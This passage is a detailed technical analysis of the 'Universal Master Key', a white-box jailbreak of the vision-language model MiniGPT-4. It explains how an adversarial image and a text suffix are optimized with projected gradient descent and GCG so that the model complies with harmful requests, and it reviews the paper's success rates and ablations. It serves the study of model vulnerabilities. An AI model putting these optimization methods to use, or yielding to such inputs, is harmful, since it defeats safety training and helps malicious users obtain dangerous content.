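# Universal Master Key: a white-box image-and-text jailbreak of vision-language models

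## Vision-language models and the two attacks behind the method

The Universal Master Key (UMK) is an attack on vision-language models (VLMs), language models that take images as well as text and answer in text. Ruofan Wang and colleagues published it in 2024. The key consists of one image and one short string of text. A user shows the image to the open model MiniGPT-4, types a harmful request, adds the string, and usually gets an answer that the model might otherwise have refused. An input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should lead it to refuse is called a jailbreak. Most of the UMK's parts come from two 2023 attacks, one for the image and one for the text. Both exploit the way a VLM turns its inputs into numbers.

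### How MiniGPT-4 takes in an image

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, and predicts the next token from the sequence of vectors so far. The sequence can also include an image if the image is first converted into vectors of the same length. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) explains that a vision-language model usually consists of a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

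MiniGPT-4 is a simple example of a VLM. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built this research model at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology from openly available components, to see whether they could reproduce some of the image skills of OpenAI's GPT-4. It is several generations behind the VLMs now in use. An image passes through it as follows.

1. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each patch, taking the other patches into account.
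2. A second network, the Q-Former, condenses these vectors. Li, Li and colleagues introduced it in *BLIP-2* (2023). It holds 32 learned "query" vectors, and each query gathers a weighted mixture of the patch vectors. Whatever the size of the image, 32 vectors of 768 numbers come out. With one of the encoders that Li and colleagues used, 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in, so about nine tenths of the numbers disappear at this point.
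3. A single linear projection, which is one matrix multiplication, converts each of the 32 vectors to the length of a word vector.
4. The language model Vicuna receives the 32 vectors in front of the user's text, between two markers that show where the image begins and ends.

Vicuna therefore receives an image as 32 token positions that contain no words. Zhu and colleagues kept the vision transformer, the Q-Former and Vicuna frozen and trained only the projection, using about five million image-caption pairs and running for about ten hours on four GPUs. They then fine-tuned the model for seven minutes on about 3,500 detailed image descriptions.

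Two features of this design help an attacker. First, every step from pixel to output probability is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can compute how a small change to any pixel would alter the probability of any given answer. Second, the 32 image vectors don't have to match the vector of any real token, so an image can give the model inputs that can't be typed using its fixed vocabulary.

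### Refusals, and inputs that get around them

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, even if it is harmful, so developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) names the two main techniques of the time. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with suitable answers, which can be refusals when the instructions are harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to score answers by how much people prefer them, and developers then train the language model to give answers that score well.

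Vicuna was trained only with instruction tuning, on conversations between people and ChatGPT, and it learned from them to refuse harmful requests. MiniGPT-4's refusals come only from the frozen Vicuna model it contains, since its own training data consisted of captions and image descriptions. It was never trained to keep refusing when an adversarial image precedes the request. Qi and colleagues also attacked a VLM based on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, including data from deliberate attempts to elicit harmful responses. MiniGPT-4 had weaker safeguards by comparison, so a successful attack on it proves less.

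An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause a neural network to make a mistake. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which changed the labels that image classifiers assigned to pictures by altering the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. In a jailbreak, the alteration can be as visible as the attacker likes, because the attacker supplies the picture and doesn't need to fool a person.

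A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

An attack is universal when one optimized input works for many different requests. It transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was optimized on (the surrogate model). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A text suffix that they optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna with 25 harmful requests also worked on 98 of 100 new requests to the same model. When they optimized suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, the better of two suffixes succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on none to Claude 2. A universal attack therefore may not transfer, and the UMK paper claims only universality.

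### Searching over pixels and searching over words

Both halves of the UMK come from a search for an input that makes some chosen text likely. The search reduces a loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the chosen text, so a lower L means the text is more likely. Images and words require different search methods.

For images the tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. The attacker computes the gradient of L with respect to the image, which gives one number for each colour value of each pixel and shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.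 Every value then moves a small fixed step α in the direction that lowers it, and a projection Π pulls any value that has strayed back into the allowed range:

x ← Π( x − α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Mądry and colleagues have a plus sign where this formula has a minus, because they raised the loss to make a classifier less confident in the correct label. A jailbreaker lowers the loss to make the model produce a particular text. The attacker also chooses how much the image may change. Qi and colleagues started some attacks from a photograph of a panda and let each colour value change by at most 16, 32 or 64 on a 255-point scale. They started others from random noise, with no limit except that the result be a valid image. Each attack ran for 5,000 steps.

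Nothing like this works directly on text, since there is no token a little to the left of another token. Trying every replacement is too slow: with a suffix of 20 tokens and Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps at every step. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm of Zou and colleagues, uses the gradient to decide which swaps deserve a trial. It represents the token at position i by a vector eᵢ as long as the vocabulary, with a one at the current token and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of L with respect to eᵢ gives a rough forecast, for every token in the vocabulary, of what would happen to the loss if that token took the place. One step of the search on a suffix s is then:

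- Shortlist: for each position i, Cᵢ = the k tokens with the largest values of −∂L/∂eᵢ
- Test: draw B random candidates s′, each with one token of s swapped for a token from the shortlist at that position, and compute L(s′) exactly for each
- Update: s ← the candidate s′ with the lowest L(s′)

The forecast is a straight-line extrapolation from a tiny change, but a swap is a large change, so the forecast is often wrong. This is why the exact test is needed. In their experiments, Zou and colleagues kept 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, giving 5,120 possible swaps. They tested 512 of these per step and ran 500 steps.

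Qi and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that searching for an adversarial image is easier than searching for adversarial text. The first is the number of possible inputs. A 224-by-224 colour image can take about 10^362,507 different values, while the 32 token positions it occupies in MiniGPT-4 could hold at most 10^128 texts from a dictionary of 10,000 words. This proves little, since a vast space can still be hard to search. The better evidence is an experiment that gave a text attack the same objective, the same 32 positions and the same number of steps as the image attack. The text attack used about twelve times the computation, and its loss stayed above that of even the most tightly constrained image.

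Qi and colleagues warned that better search methods for text might narrow the gap. Their text attack used AutoPrompt, a method from 2020 that considers swaps at only one position per step. GCG, which appeared a few weeks after their paper, considers swaps at all positions. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues found that a universal suffix from GCG worked on 84% of new requests, against 35% for AutoPrompt. Some of the weakness that Qi and colleagues measured in text attacks therefore came from the optimizer.

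### What VAJM and GCG aim for

The two earlier attacks also differ in the text they try to make the model likely to produce, and this difference shaped the UMK more than the choice of algorithm did.

The image attack of Qi and colleagues goes by several names. The UMK paper calls it VAJM, and other papers call it VAA or Visual-jailbreak. Its target is a corpus of 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humankind in general. With yᵢ for the sentences and x for the image, the loss is

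L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x)

The attacker optimizes the image without any user request, and only afterwards places a harmful instruction after it. Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by adjusting its input instead of its weights. They suggest that the 66 sentences serve as a few examples of how a jailbroken model talks, and that the model generalizes from them. They were surprised that the same image also made MiniGPT-4 more willing to help with violent crime and disinformation, since they had not optimized it on those subjects. Still, the loss rewards hateful text, not doing what the user asked.

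GCG has nearly the opposite aim. Its target is an affirmative opening, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request:

L(s) = −log p(affirmative opening | request, s)

The reasoning is that a model predicts each token from those before it, so an answer that begins by agreeing will probably go on to comply. Zou and colleagues included the restatement because a search that targeted only the word "Sure" might find a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, which the model would agree to do. To make the suffix universal, they add up the losses over several requests, and bring in a new request only once the current suffix works on the earlier ones. They released the attack with AdvBench, whose harmful instructions each come with a matching affirmative opening. The released file contains 520 of these instructions, while the paper describes 500.

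GCG's loss covers only the opening of the response, so a response can satisfy it completely by agreeing to help and still contain nothing harmful. VAJM produces harmful text, but that text may not answer the question. The UMK applies the two objectives in turn to address both problems.

GCG was an attack on text-only models, but it can be applied to MiniGPT-4 without modification. Qi and colleagues point out that MiniGPT-4 without an image is just Vicuna, one of the models Zou and colleagues used to develop their suffixes.

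### Publication and the claim to be first

Wang and colleagues posted their paper in May 2024 and published it at ACM Multimedia later that year. An earlier attack had already targeted both the text and the image input of a VLM, so their claim that the UMK is the first to do so is wrong if read literally. Zhang, Yi and Sang described that attack, Co-Attack, at the same conference in 2022, in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. Co-Attack alters an image by at most 2 steps in 255 and replaces one word of the accompanying text. The paper reports that the two changes can cancel each other out if the attacker chooses them separately, but that together they work better than either one alone. In one test, the model ALBEF had to find the right caption for a picture, and the attack succeeded in 59.2% of cases with a changed image, 7.3% with a changed word, and 66.4%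 with both.

ALBEF and the other targets of Co-Attack match or classify images and texts and do not hold conversations. That difference alone is not enough to support the claim, because *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) altered images and texts together to attack five models on six tasks, including writing captions and answering questions about pictures. Its method first attacks each input separately and, if that fails, updates the image using one reworded text after another as a guide. But *VLATTACK* aimed to cause wrong answers and required the altered text to keep its meaning, whereas a jailbreak aims to make a model break its own rules.

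The earlier jailbreaks of chat models optimized the image but not the text. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) pairs an adversarial image with generic prompts. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and colleagues treat as concurrent work, optimizes only an image.

So the claim holds only in the narrower sense that none of these earlier attacks optimizes an image and a text together to jailbreak a chat VLM. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* followed soon after, in June 2024, with a similar pairing of image and text. Its image is also meant to work for any request, but a language model rewrites the text for each harmful purpose based on failed attempts, while the UMK's suffix stays the same for every request.

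## How the image and the suffix are optimized

### The threat model

*White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a malicious user sends a vision-language model one image and one message, and the model answers once. The user has white-box access to the model and wants content that the system prompt or safety training would normally block.

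The Universal Master Key paper considers white-box access a reasonable assumption because open VLMs already contain enough knowledge to be useful to an attacker, who doesn't need a closed one. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, or write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, without optimizing an image. An attack through the inputs matters more when the person using it can't change the model, and Qi and colleagues describe two such situations. A company may run an open model as an online service, and an attacker can then optimize an image against the public weights and send it to the service. A finished universal jailbreak can also spread over the internet to people with no technical knowledge. In both situations, white-box access is needed only to make the key, not to use it on the same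 model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also treats universal attacks as a stronger threat than attacks made for a single request, because attackers can reuse them with little adaptation.

### Why there are two objectives

Wang and colleagues designed the UMK to address a weakness they saw in each of the two earlier attacks. They found that a VAJM image, which is optimized without a request, weakens the model's ability to follow instructions. In one example, a user asks for a computer virus and MiniGPT-4 responds with a tirade against humankind that mentions a virus but contains no code.

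To study GCG's weakness in images, Wang and colleagues built a baseline called GCG-V, which optimizes an image toward the affirmative opening and uses no suffix. When a user asked for a message encouraging self-harm, the attacked model agreed to write one but then wrote a supportive message urging the reader to seek help. They attribute this to a conflict inside the model between completing the task and staying harmless. The example is hand-picked, so it shows that this failure happens but not how often.

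The UMK attack first optimizes the image to make toxic text likely, then optimizes the image and the suffix together to make affirmative openings likely. This is meant to get the model to accept the task while it is in a state that favours harmful content. The paper describes the first stage as giving the image "toxic semantics". That description relies on the suggestion by Qi and colleagues that the model generalizes from the 66 sentences.

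### The two losses

The image stage minimizes VAJM's loss over the same sentences. It looks for

x* = argminₓ Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ −log p(yᵢ | x, ∅)

x is the image prefix, yᵢ is the i-th toxic sentence, m is the number of sentences (66), and ∅ is an empty text input. The term p(yᵢ | x, ∅) is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the image and the tokens before it. Its negative logarithm is therefore a sum with one term per token. "Argmin" means the x that makes the total smallest. Qi and colleagues obtained the sentences by prompting an early LLaMA model without safety training and selecting from its output by hand. Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA, so the target text resembles its base model's output, which may make it easier to elicit.

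The joint stage starts from the image that the image stage produced and looks for

(x*, s*) = argminₓ,ₛ Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ −log p(tᵢ | x, gᵢ‖s)

In this formula, gᵢ is a harmful request, tᵢ is the matching affirmative opening, s is the text suffix, and ‖ joins two strings. The n pairs, also 66 in number, are drawn at random from AdvBench. As in GCG, summing the losses over many requests is meant to make the result universal.

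In MiniGPT-4's chat template, Vicuna receives, in order, a system message, the 32 image vectors, the request, the 20 suffix tokens, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The joint loss doesn't include the toxic sentences, so the image stage affects the finished key only by providing a starting point. The joint stage is long enough to move a colour value across its whole range more than seven times, and nothing in the method stops it from erasing the toxicity that the image stage put in. An experiment is needed to determine whether the toxicity survives.

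### Algorithm 1 and its settings

Wang and colleagues ran the attack on MiniGPT-4 with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Their Algorithm 1 appears below with the published settings and one sign corrected.

The image stage starts from random noise and repeats these steps 5,000 times:

1. Draw 8 of the 66 toxic sentences.
2. Compute L, the sum of −log p(yᵢ | x, ∅) over those 8.
3. Update the image: x ← clip( x − α · sign(∇ₓL) ), where "clip" is the projection onto valid colour values.

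The joint stage adds a starting suffix of 20 tokens and repeats these steps 2,000 times:

1. Draw 8 of the 66 pairs of request and opening.
2. Compute L, which is now the sum of −log p(tᵢ | x, gᵢ‖s) over those 8.
3. Update the image with the same formula as before.
4. On every tenth iteration, also take one GCG step on the suffix, testing 250 candidates and keeping the one with the lowest L.

The "every tenth" comes from a setting called the image-text attack ratio. It sets ten image updates for every suffix update but gives neither input more weight in the loss. The suffix gets 200 updates in total, an average of ten per position. It is probably updated less often because each update takes much more computation. An image update takes one forward and one backward pass over 8 examples, while a suffix update tests 250 candidates on 8 examples each, for 2,000 forward evaluations. Over the whole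 attack, the search tests 50,000 candidate suffixes. A standard GCG run by Zou and colleagues tested 256,000, about five times as many.

Most of the image settings come from Qi and colleagues. They stopped at 5,000 iterations because the loss levels off around then, and chose batches of 8 because larger ones could exceed their GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory and smaller ones could make the optimization unstable. Wang and colleagues give the step size α as 1. This must mean 1 on a colour scale from 0 to 255, since Qi and colleagues used 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, a step of 1 would push every colour value to one end of the range or the other at each iteration.

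For GCG, Zou and colleagues got better results by adding requests gradually. UMK's joint stage instead draws from all 66 requests from the start and evaluates each swap on only 8 of them, so a swap that improves results on those 8 may worsen them on the others. The image then gets ten updates on fresh batches before the next swap, which may offset some of that harm.

The paper omits two details needed to replicate the attack. It says only that the suffix starts from "a predefined strategy", and it doesn't give the number of tokens the search shortlists for each position.

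### A plus sign that should be a minus

The printed algorithm mistakenly uses a plus sign in both image updates: x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ). Adding the signed gradient raises L, which would make the toxic sentences and the affirmative openings less likely. The suffix update correctly picks the candidate with the lowest loss, so the image and suffix updates would move the loss in opposite directions.

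The plus sign matches the formula of Mądry and colleagues, who wanted to raise the loss. It would also be right for the UMK if L were the log-probability, but Algorithm 1 defines L as the negative log-probability, so the update needs a minus sign, as in the version above.

The slip probably affects only the printed text, not the code, since the loss that Wang and colleagues plot trends downward during the attack. Other misprints are harmless. For instance, the list of settings uses r for the attack ratio, the number of candidates and the number of iterations.

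### A toy example

A model with one pixel and a one-word suffix is enough to show both kinds of update. Let the probability that its answer begins with "Sure" be

p = σ(−3 + 2x + s), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The pixel x can take any value from 0 to 1, while the word score s can take only the values of words in the vocabulary. The loss is L = −log p, where log is the natural logarithm.

| | x | s | p | L |
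|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| After an image step | 0.6 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| After a word swap | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

At the start, the gradient of L with respect to x is −1.76, so raising x lowers the loss. A step of α = 0.1 raises the pixel to 0.6. The printed algorithm has a plus sign in this step, which would have lowered the pixel to 0.4 and raised the loss to 2.31.

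For the word swap, suppose the vocabulary contains a word with a score of 1.5. The gradient with respect to s is now −0.86, and a linear estimate based on it gives a loss of about 0.7 after the swap. The exact loss is 0.85, so the estimate correctly predicts a decrease but overstates it.

In this toy model, changing the pixel alone can't lower the loss enough. With the pixel at its maximum of 1, the loss is 1.31 with the original word and 0.47 after the swap. A real image has about 150,000 colour values to adjust, so changing the image alone may be enough for MiniGPT-4.

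### One backward pass for two kinds of input

Backpropagation computes gradients by working backward from the loss, one operation at a time. In the toy model, x and s affect the loss only through the sum z = −3 + 2x + s. The backward pass first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to z, which is p − 1 = −0.88 at the starting values of x and s. Multiplying this number by 2 gives the gradient for the pixel x, and multiplying it by 1 gives the gradient for the word s. The two gradients share every step of the computation except this last multiplication.

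The same holds for MiniGPT-4 on a larger scale. The image vectors and the suffix's token vectors have the same length and sit in the same sequence, so one backward pass through Vicuna yields a gradient for each. The pass continues from the image vectors through the linear projection, the Q-Former and the vision transformer to the pixels. Multiplying the token vectors' gradients by Vicuna's table of token vectors is enough to get the gradients that GCG needs for its shortlist. Wang and colleagues compare this to updating different pixels of one image at the same time.

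The saving is limited because nine out of ten iterations don't use the token gradients. On the tenth, the algorithm as printed changes the image before computing them, which strictly requires a second backward pass. Testing the candidates also takes most of the computation in a suffix update. Zou and colleagues call such forward evaluations by far the dominant computation in GCG.

A more important benefit of optimizing the image and suffix together is that they can adapt to each other. The search tests each candidate suffix with the current image, and the image is then adjusted to fit the chosen suffix. This makes no difference in the toy model, where x and s are added together and the best word is the same for every x. It can matter in a real language model, because the effect of a token depends on everything else in the sequence.

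### Why the key fits one model

The attack computes every gradient through the weights of one model, and another model may respond differently to the same input. Suppose a second toy model has the formula σ(−3 − 2x + s) and gives the new word a score of −0.5 instead of 1.5. The two updates that more than tripled the probability of "Sure" in the first model would halve it in this one, from 1.8% to 0.9%.

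Both the image and the suffix are hard to transfer between real VLMs. A different vision encoder turns the same pixels into different vectors. The suffix is passed on as text, which a different tokenizer may split into tokens other than the 20 the search chose. Wang and colleagues report that the UMK transfers poorly and blame differences in architecture, parameters and tokenizers. They add that the key is close to gibberish and that what it conveys varies greatly between models.

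The tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. The best of three suffixes from Zou and colleagues succeeded on nearly all requests to several open models it had not been optimized on, including some with different vocabularies. But they had optimized each suffix on two or four models at once, which favours strings that work more generally. Those models shared a tokenizer, so their token gradients had matching entries and could be added together. The UMK's loss involves only MiniGPT-4, so its optimization doesn't favour inputs that also work on other models.

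The long search may make this worse. When Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on four models, its success on black-box models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, which they took as a sign of overfitting to those four. UMK updates its image 7,000 times on a single model, so the image could plausibly overfit in the same way, although Zou and colleagues tested only text.

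## Success rates on MiniGPT-4 and what produces them

### The main test

Wang and colleagues measured their key by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, or of sampled answers that comply, according to a judge. For the main test, they tried each attack on MiniGPT-4 with 100 randomly chosen AdvBench instructions that they had not used for optimization, and judged the answers by hand.

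| Attack | ASR on the 66 optimization requests | ASR on 100 new requests | 95% interval for new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37% | 28–47% |
| GCG (text only) | 68.2% | 50% | 40–60% |
| VAJM (image only) | – | 64% | 54–73% |
| GCG-V (image only) | 89.4% | 83% | 74–89% |
| UMK (image and text) | 100% | 96% | 90–98% |

Wang and colleagues published no intervals. The last column gives Wilson intervals, which show the range of underlying success rates that fit a result on 100 requests.

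MiniGPT-4 complied with 37% of the harmful requests without any attack (first row), so the attack explains only part of the UMK's 96% success rate (last row). At most 37 of the UMK's 96 successes can be requests that the model had already answered, so at least 59 came from the 63 requests that had failed without an attack. By the same arithmetic, GCG-V succeeded on at least 46 of those 63, VAJM on at least 27 and GCG on at least 13. The UMK therefore worked on nearly all the requests that had failed without an attack, but MiniGPT-4 wasn't very resistant to begin with.

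An answer counted as a success only if it was harmful and carried out the request, so VAJM's off-topic tirades and GCG-V's harmless follow-ups counted as failures.

GCG's result is surprisingly low. Its suffix failed on about a third of the requests that Wang and colleagues had optimized it on, so poor generalization can't fully explain this. Zou and colleagues had reported 98 successes in 100 on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. MiniGPT-4 contains a larger Vicuna and puts an image before the request, and either difference could make the attack harder. Another likely reason for the low result is that the two teams judged answers differently.

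### What counts as a success

Zou and colleagues released an automatic judge based on string matching, which looks for set phrases in an answer. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that this judge agreed with the majority vote of three experts on only 56% of answers. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested a keyword judge on answers to AdvBench requests. Among the answers that experts had judged not to be jailbreaks, the keyword judge counted 53.2% as jailbreaks. A judge of this kind can easily count an answer as a success when the model agrees to the request but then provides nothing harmful. Hand judging catches such cases, so it would give GCG a lower success rate even if the suffix worked equally well.

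Even the choice of automatic tool can change the measured rate a great deal. Qi and colleagues ran 1,000 harmful prompts through MiniGPT-4 and used three tools to rate the answers. Without an attack, the tools flagged 7.8%, 9.4% and 36.3% of answers. With an unconstrained adversarial image, they flagged 21.0%, 23.2% and 48.2%. The rise was 12 to 14 points on all three tools, although the rates themselves differed widely.

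*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they accurately estimate the same quantity. It makes sense to compare the rows of the table above, which share a model, a set of requests and a method of judging, but not to compare the UMK's 96% with the 98% of Zou and colleagues.

Human judges also disagree. The three experts in *JailbreakBench* agreed on about 95% of answers, and the three in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* agreed on 93%. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts who each labelled 700 answers agreed on 93.43%. Wang and colleagues do not report a rate of agreement between judges. If theirs was typical, a second judge would have changed the verdict on perhaps 5% to 7% of answers, which is more than the difference in success rate between some versions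 of the attack.

Such disagreements probably affect some attacks more than others. An answer that agrees and then drifts into something harmless, or one that is hateful but off the subject, is harder to classify than a plain refusal or a full answer. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers rated the same 40 answers. Their reliability was 0.88 for the overall verdict of unsafe, but 0.63 for whether an answer enabled harm and 0.54 for whether it legitimized harm. GCG-V and VAJM produce many answers that drift or are off the subject, so a more lenient judge than Wang and colleagues would probably have found a smaller gap between these two attacks and the UMK.

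### Forty instructions in four categories

The 100 test requests come from the same collection as the 66 used for optimization, which makes them a fairly easy test of universality. Wang and colleagues also used the 40 instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote to evaluate VAJM. These are requests for attacks on people's identity, disinformation, help with violence or crime, and hostility toward the human race (labeled "X-risk"). MiniGPT-4 answered each instruction five times, choosing each token at random from the most likely ones.

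Neither paper states the category sizes, but they can be inferred from the percentages. If the categories contain 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions, with five answers per instruction, every rate that Wang and colleagues report corresponds to a whole number of answers. The same sizes fit all but one of the rates reported by Qi and colleagues, who sampled ten answers per instruction. The exception, 50.1% for violence and crime without an attack, can't be a share of 150 answers and is probably a misprint for 50.0%. The category sizes make it possible to calculate an overall rate for each attack.

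| Attack | Identity attack (65 answers) | Disinformation (45) | Violence/crime (75) | X-risk (15) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 53.3% | 57.3% | 33.3% | 46.0% |
| GCG | 49.2% | 48.9% | 57.3% | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| VAJM | 81.5% | 82.2% | 85.3% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GCG-V | 66.2% | 64.4% | 84.0% | 6.7% | 68.0% |
| UMK | 87.7% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 46.7% | 90.5% |

The baseline here is 46%, even higher than on AdvBench. GCG-V did better than VAJM on AdvBench, which supplied GCG-V's optimization requests, but VAJM does better here, where the instructions are closer to the hateful sentences it uses. The UMK, which uses both kinds of data, comes first on both tests. This is good evidence that the combination works on a wider range of requests than either objective alone.

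VAJM's result also helps check the judging. Qi and colleagues reported success rates for their unconstrained image that work out to 82.3% overall, and Wang and colleagues got 81.5% when they reproduced the attack. The two teams seem to have applied similar standards, at least for this attack, though Qi and colleagues warn that manual evaluation has no universally recognized standard.

UMK's nine-point lead over VAJM is less certain than a test with 200 answers might suggest. If all the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. But the test used five answers to each of 40 instructions, and answers to the same instruction tend to succeed or fail together. It therefore provides less information than 200 separate instructions would, and possibly little more than 40 answers would.

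X-risk is the only category where the UMK does worse than VAJM. Wang and colleagues point out that most X-risk instructions are questions, while the requests used to optimize the UMK are commands. This is a plausible explanation, since "Sure, here is" is an awkward way to begin answering a question. GCG-V, which optimizes only for such openings, got one harmful answer out of 15, fewer than the five that the model gave with no attack. VAJM also has the advantage that 17 of its 66 target sentences are about humankind, and it has no second stage that could weaken their influence.

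This difference may be due to chance, however. The UMK succeeded on 7 of 15 answers to three instructions, and VAJM on 9. When Qi and colleagues tested four images with progressively looser limits on how far they could change, the X-risk rate went from 50.0% to 73.3%, down to 53.3% and back up to 63.3%. Those rates varied by up to 23 points with twice as many answers, so a 13-point difference here is not unusual.

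### Toxic text from the image alone

The best evidence on whether the image remains toxic after the joint stage comes from tests on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that language models tend to continue with toxic text. Wang and colleagues used its "challenging" subset of 1,225 prompts. They tested only the images, leaving out GCG and the UMK's suffix, because the task is to continue a text.

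Two classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, scored each continuation for six kinds of toxicity. A continuation counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Image | Any toxicity (Detoxify) | Any toxicity (Perspective) | Profanity (Perspective) | Identity attack (Perspective) | Severe toxicity (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.62% | 34.31% | 25.23% | 1.60% | 1.18% |
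| VAJM | 61.96% | 67.17% | 43.44% | 18.05% | 7.69% |
| GCG-V | 56.34% | 71.98% | 57.05% | 6.42% | 2.09% |
| UMK | 68.70% | 76.98% | 62.80% | 7.34% | 1.67% |

The UMK's image produced the most toxic text according to both classifiers, but the order of the other two attacks depends on the classifier. Wang and colleagues conclude that the joint stage made the image more toxic, and suggest that optimizing it together with a suffix may have led the search to a better image.

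The results for individual kinds of toxicity complicate that conclusion. VAJM's image raised identity attacks from 1.60% to 18.05%. The UMK's image stage is nearly the same attack, yet the finished UMK image reached only 7.34%, close to GCG-V's 6.42%. It barely raised severe toxicity above the rate with no attack, and most of its lead came from profanity. The joint stage therefore probably erased much of what the image stage had added, leaving an image with effects closer to those of GCG-V's, but with somewhat more profanity.

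GCG-V's score also casts doubt on what the test measures. Wang and colleagues never optimized that image on toxic sentences, but it more than doubled the rate of continuations that Perspective rated toxic. An image that makes the model more compliant may also make it more likely to continue an offensive text in the same style, so a high score could reflect compliance as well as any "toxic semantics" in the image.

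MiniGPT-4 had a high baseline here too. In the same test by Qi and colleagues, 34.8% of its continuations were toxic without any attack, according to Perspective, compared with 9.2% for a VLM built on the more thoroughly trained LLaMA-2-Chat.

### Taking the method apart

The UMK adds a toxic stage and a text suffix to GCG-V. Wang and colleagues tested each change separately on the 100 AdvBench requests.

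| | Image alone | Image and suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative openings only | 83% (GCG-V) | 92% |
| Toxic sentences, then affirmative openings | 89% | 96% (UMK) |

The paper reports 88% in its text but 89% in its table. The table is probably right, because the text also reports a 6-point improvement over GCG-V's 83%.

The suffix raised the success rate by 9 points without the toxic stage and by 7 points with it. The toxic stage raised it by 6 points without the suffix and by 4 with it. The two changes seem to help in different ways, since neither makes the other redundant. Most of the gain still comes from the image, as GCG-V alone accounts for 46 of the 59 points between no attack and the full UMK.

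It is harder to establish how much the toxic sentences themselves help. The toxic stage adds 5,000 updates to the image before the joint stage begins. If the versions without it ran only for the joint stage's default 2,000 iterations, some of the improvement could come from longer optimization. A fairer comparison would use the same 5,000 updates to optimize the image for affirmative openings.

The evidence for joint optimization has a similar gap. No experiment combines an image and a suffix that were optimized separately, so the improvement from adding a suffix doesn't show that the two had to be optimized together.

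To show what the text contributes, Wang and colleagues also plot the loss just before and after each suffix update. The loss drops clearly, even late in the attack. But the search picks the candidate suffix with the lowest loss on the current batch of requests, so a drop on that batch is almost guaranteed. Measuring the loss on requests outside the batch would have been more informative.

Another experiment replaced the suffix with a second adversarial image. Wang and colleagues optimized both images at once, with the same two objectives. Two images occupy 64 token positions in MiniGPT-4, while an image and a suffix occupy 52, and image vectors are easier to optimize than words. One might therefore expect two images to work better. On the 40 instructions they worked worse:

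| Attack | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence/crime | X-risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | 78.5% | 68.9% | 85.3% | 6.7% | 73.5% |
| Image and suffix (UMK) | 87.7% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 46.7% | 90.5% |

With two images, the model was more likely to repeat its affirmative opening or stop right after it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images may together outweigh the request, since both push toward an affirmative opening. They also suggest that the model may handle two images poorly because developers usually train VLMs on pairs of one image and one text.

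If the second explanation is right, the unfamiliar input format weakened the two-image attack, so the experiment is little evidence about the value of text. Position may also matter, since the suffix comes right before the model's answer, while the images come before the request. The most useful comparison would be with one image optimized with both objectives, but Wang and colleagues didn't report how that does on these 40 instructions. Without it, we can't tell whether the second image helped a little or did harm.

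### Which differences could be chance

On 100 requests, the 95% interval for the success rate of the full UMK runs from 90% to 98%, which overlaps heavily with the 85% to 96% interval for the version without the toxic stage. Because both versions were tested on the same requests, McNemar's test can compare them more precisely. It uses only the requests on which two attacks had different outcomes, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would divide those requests at least as unevenly.

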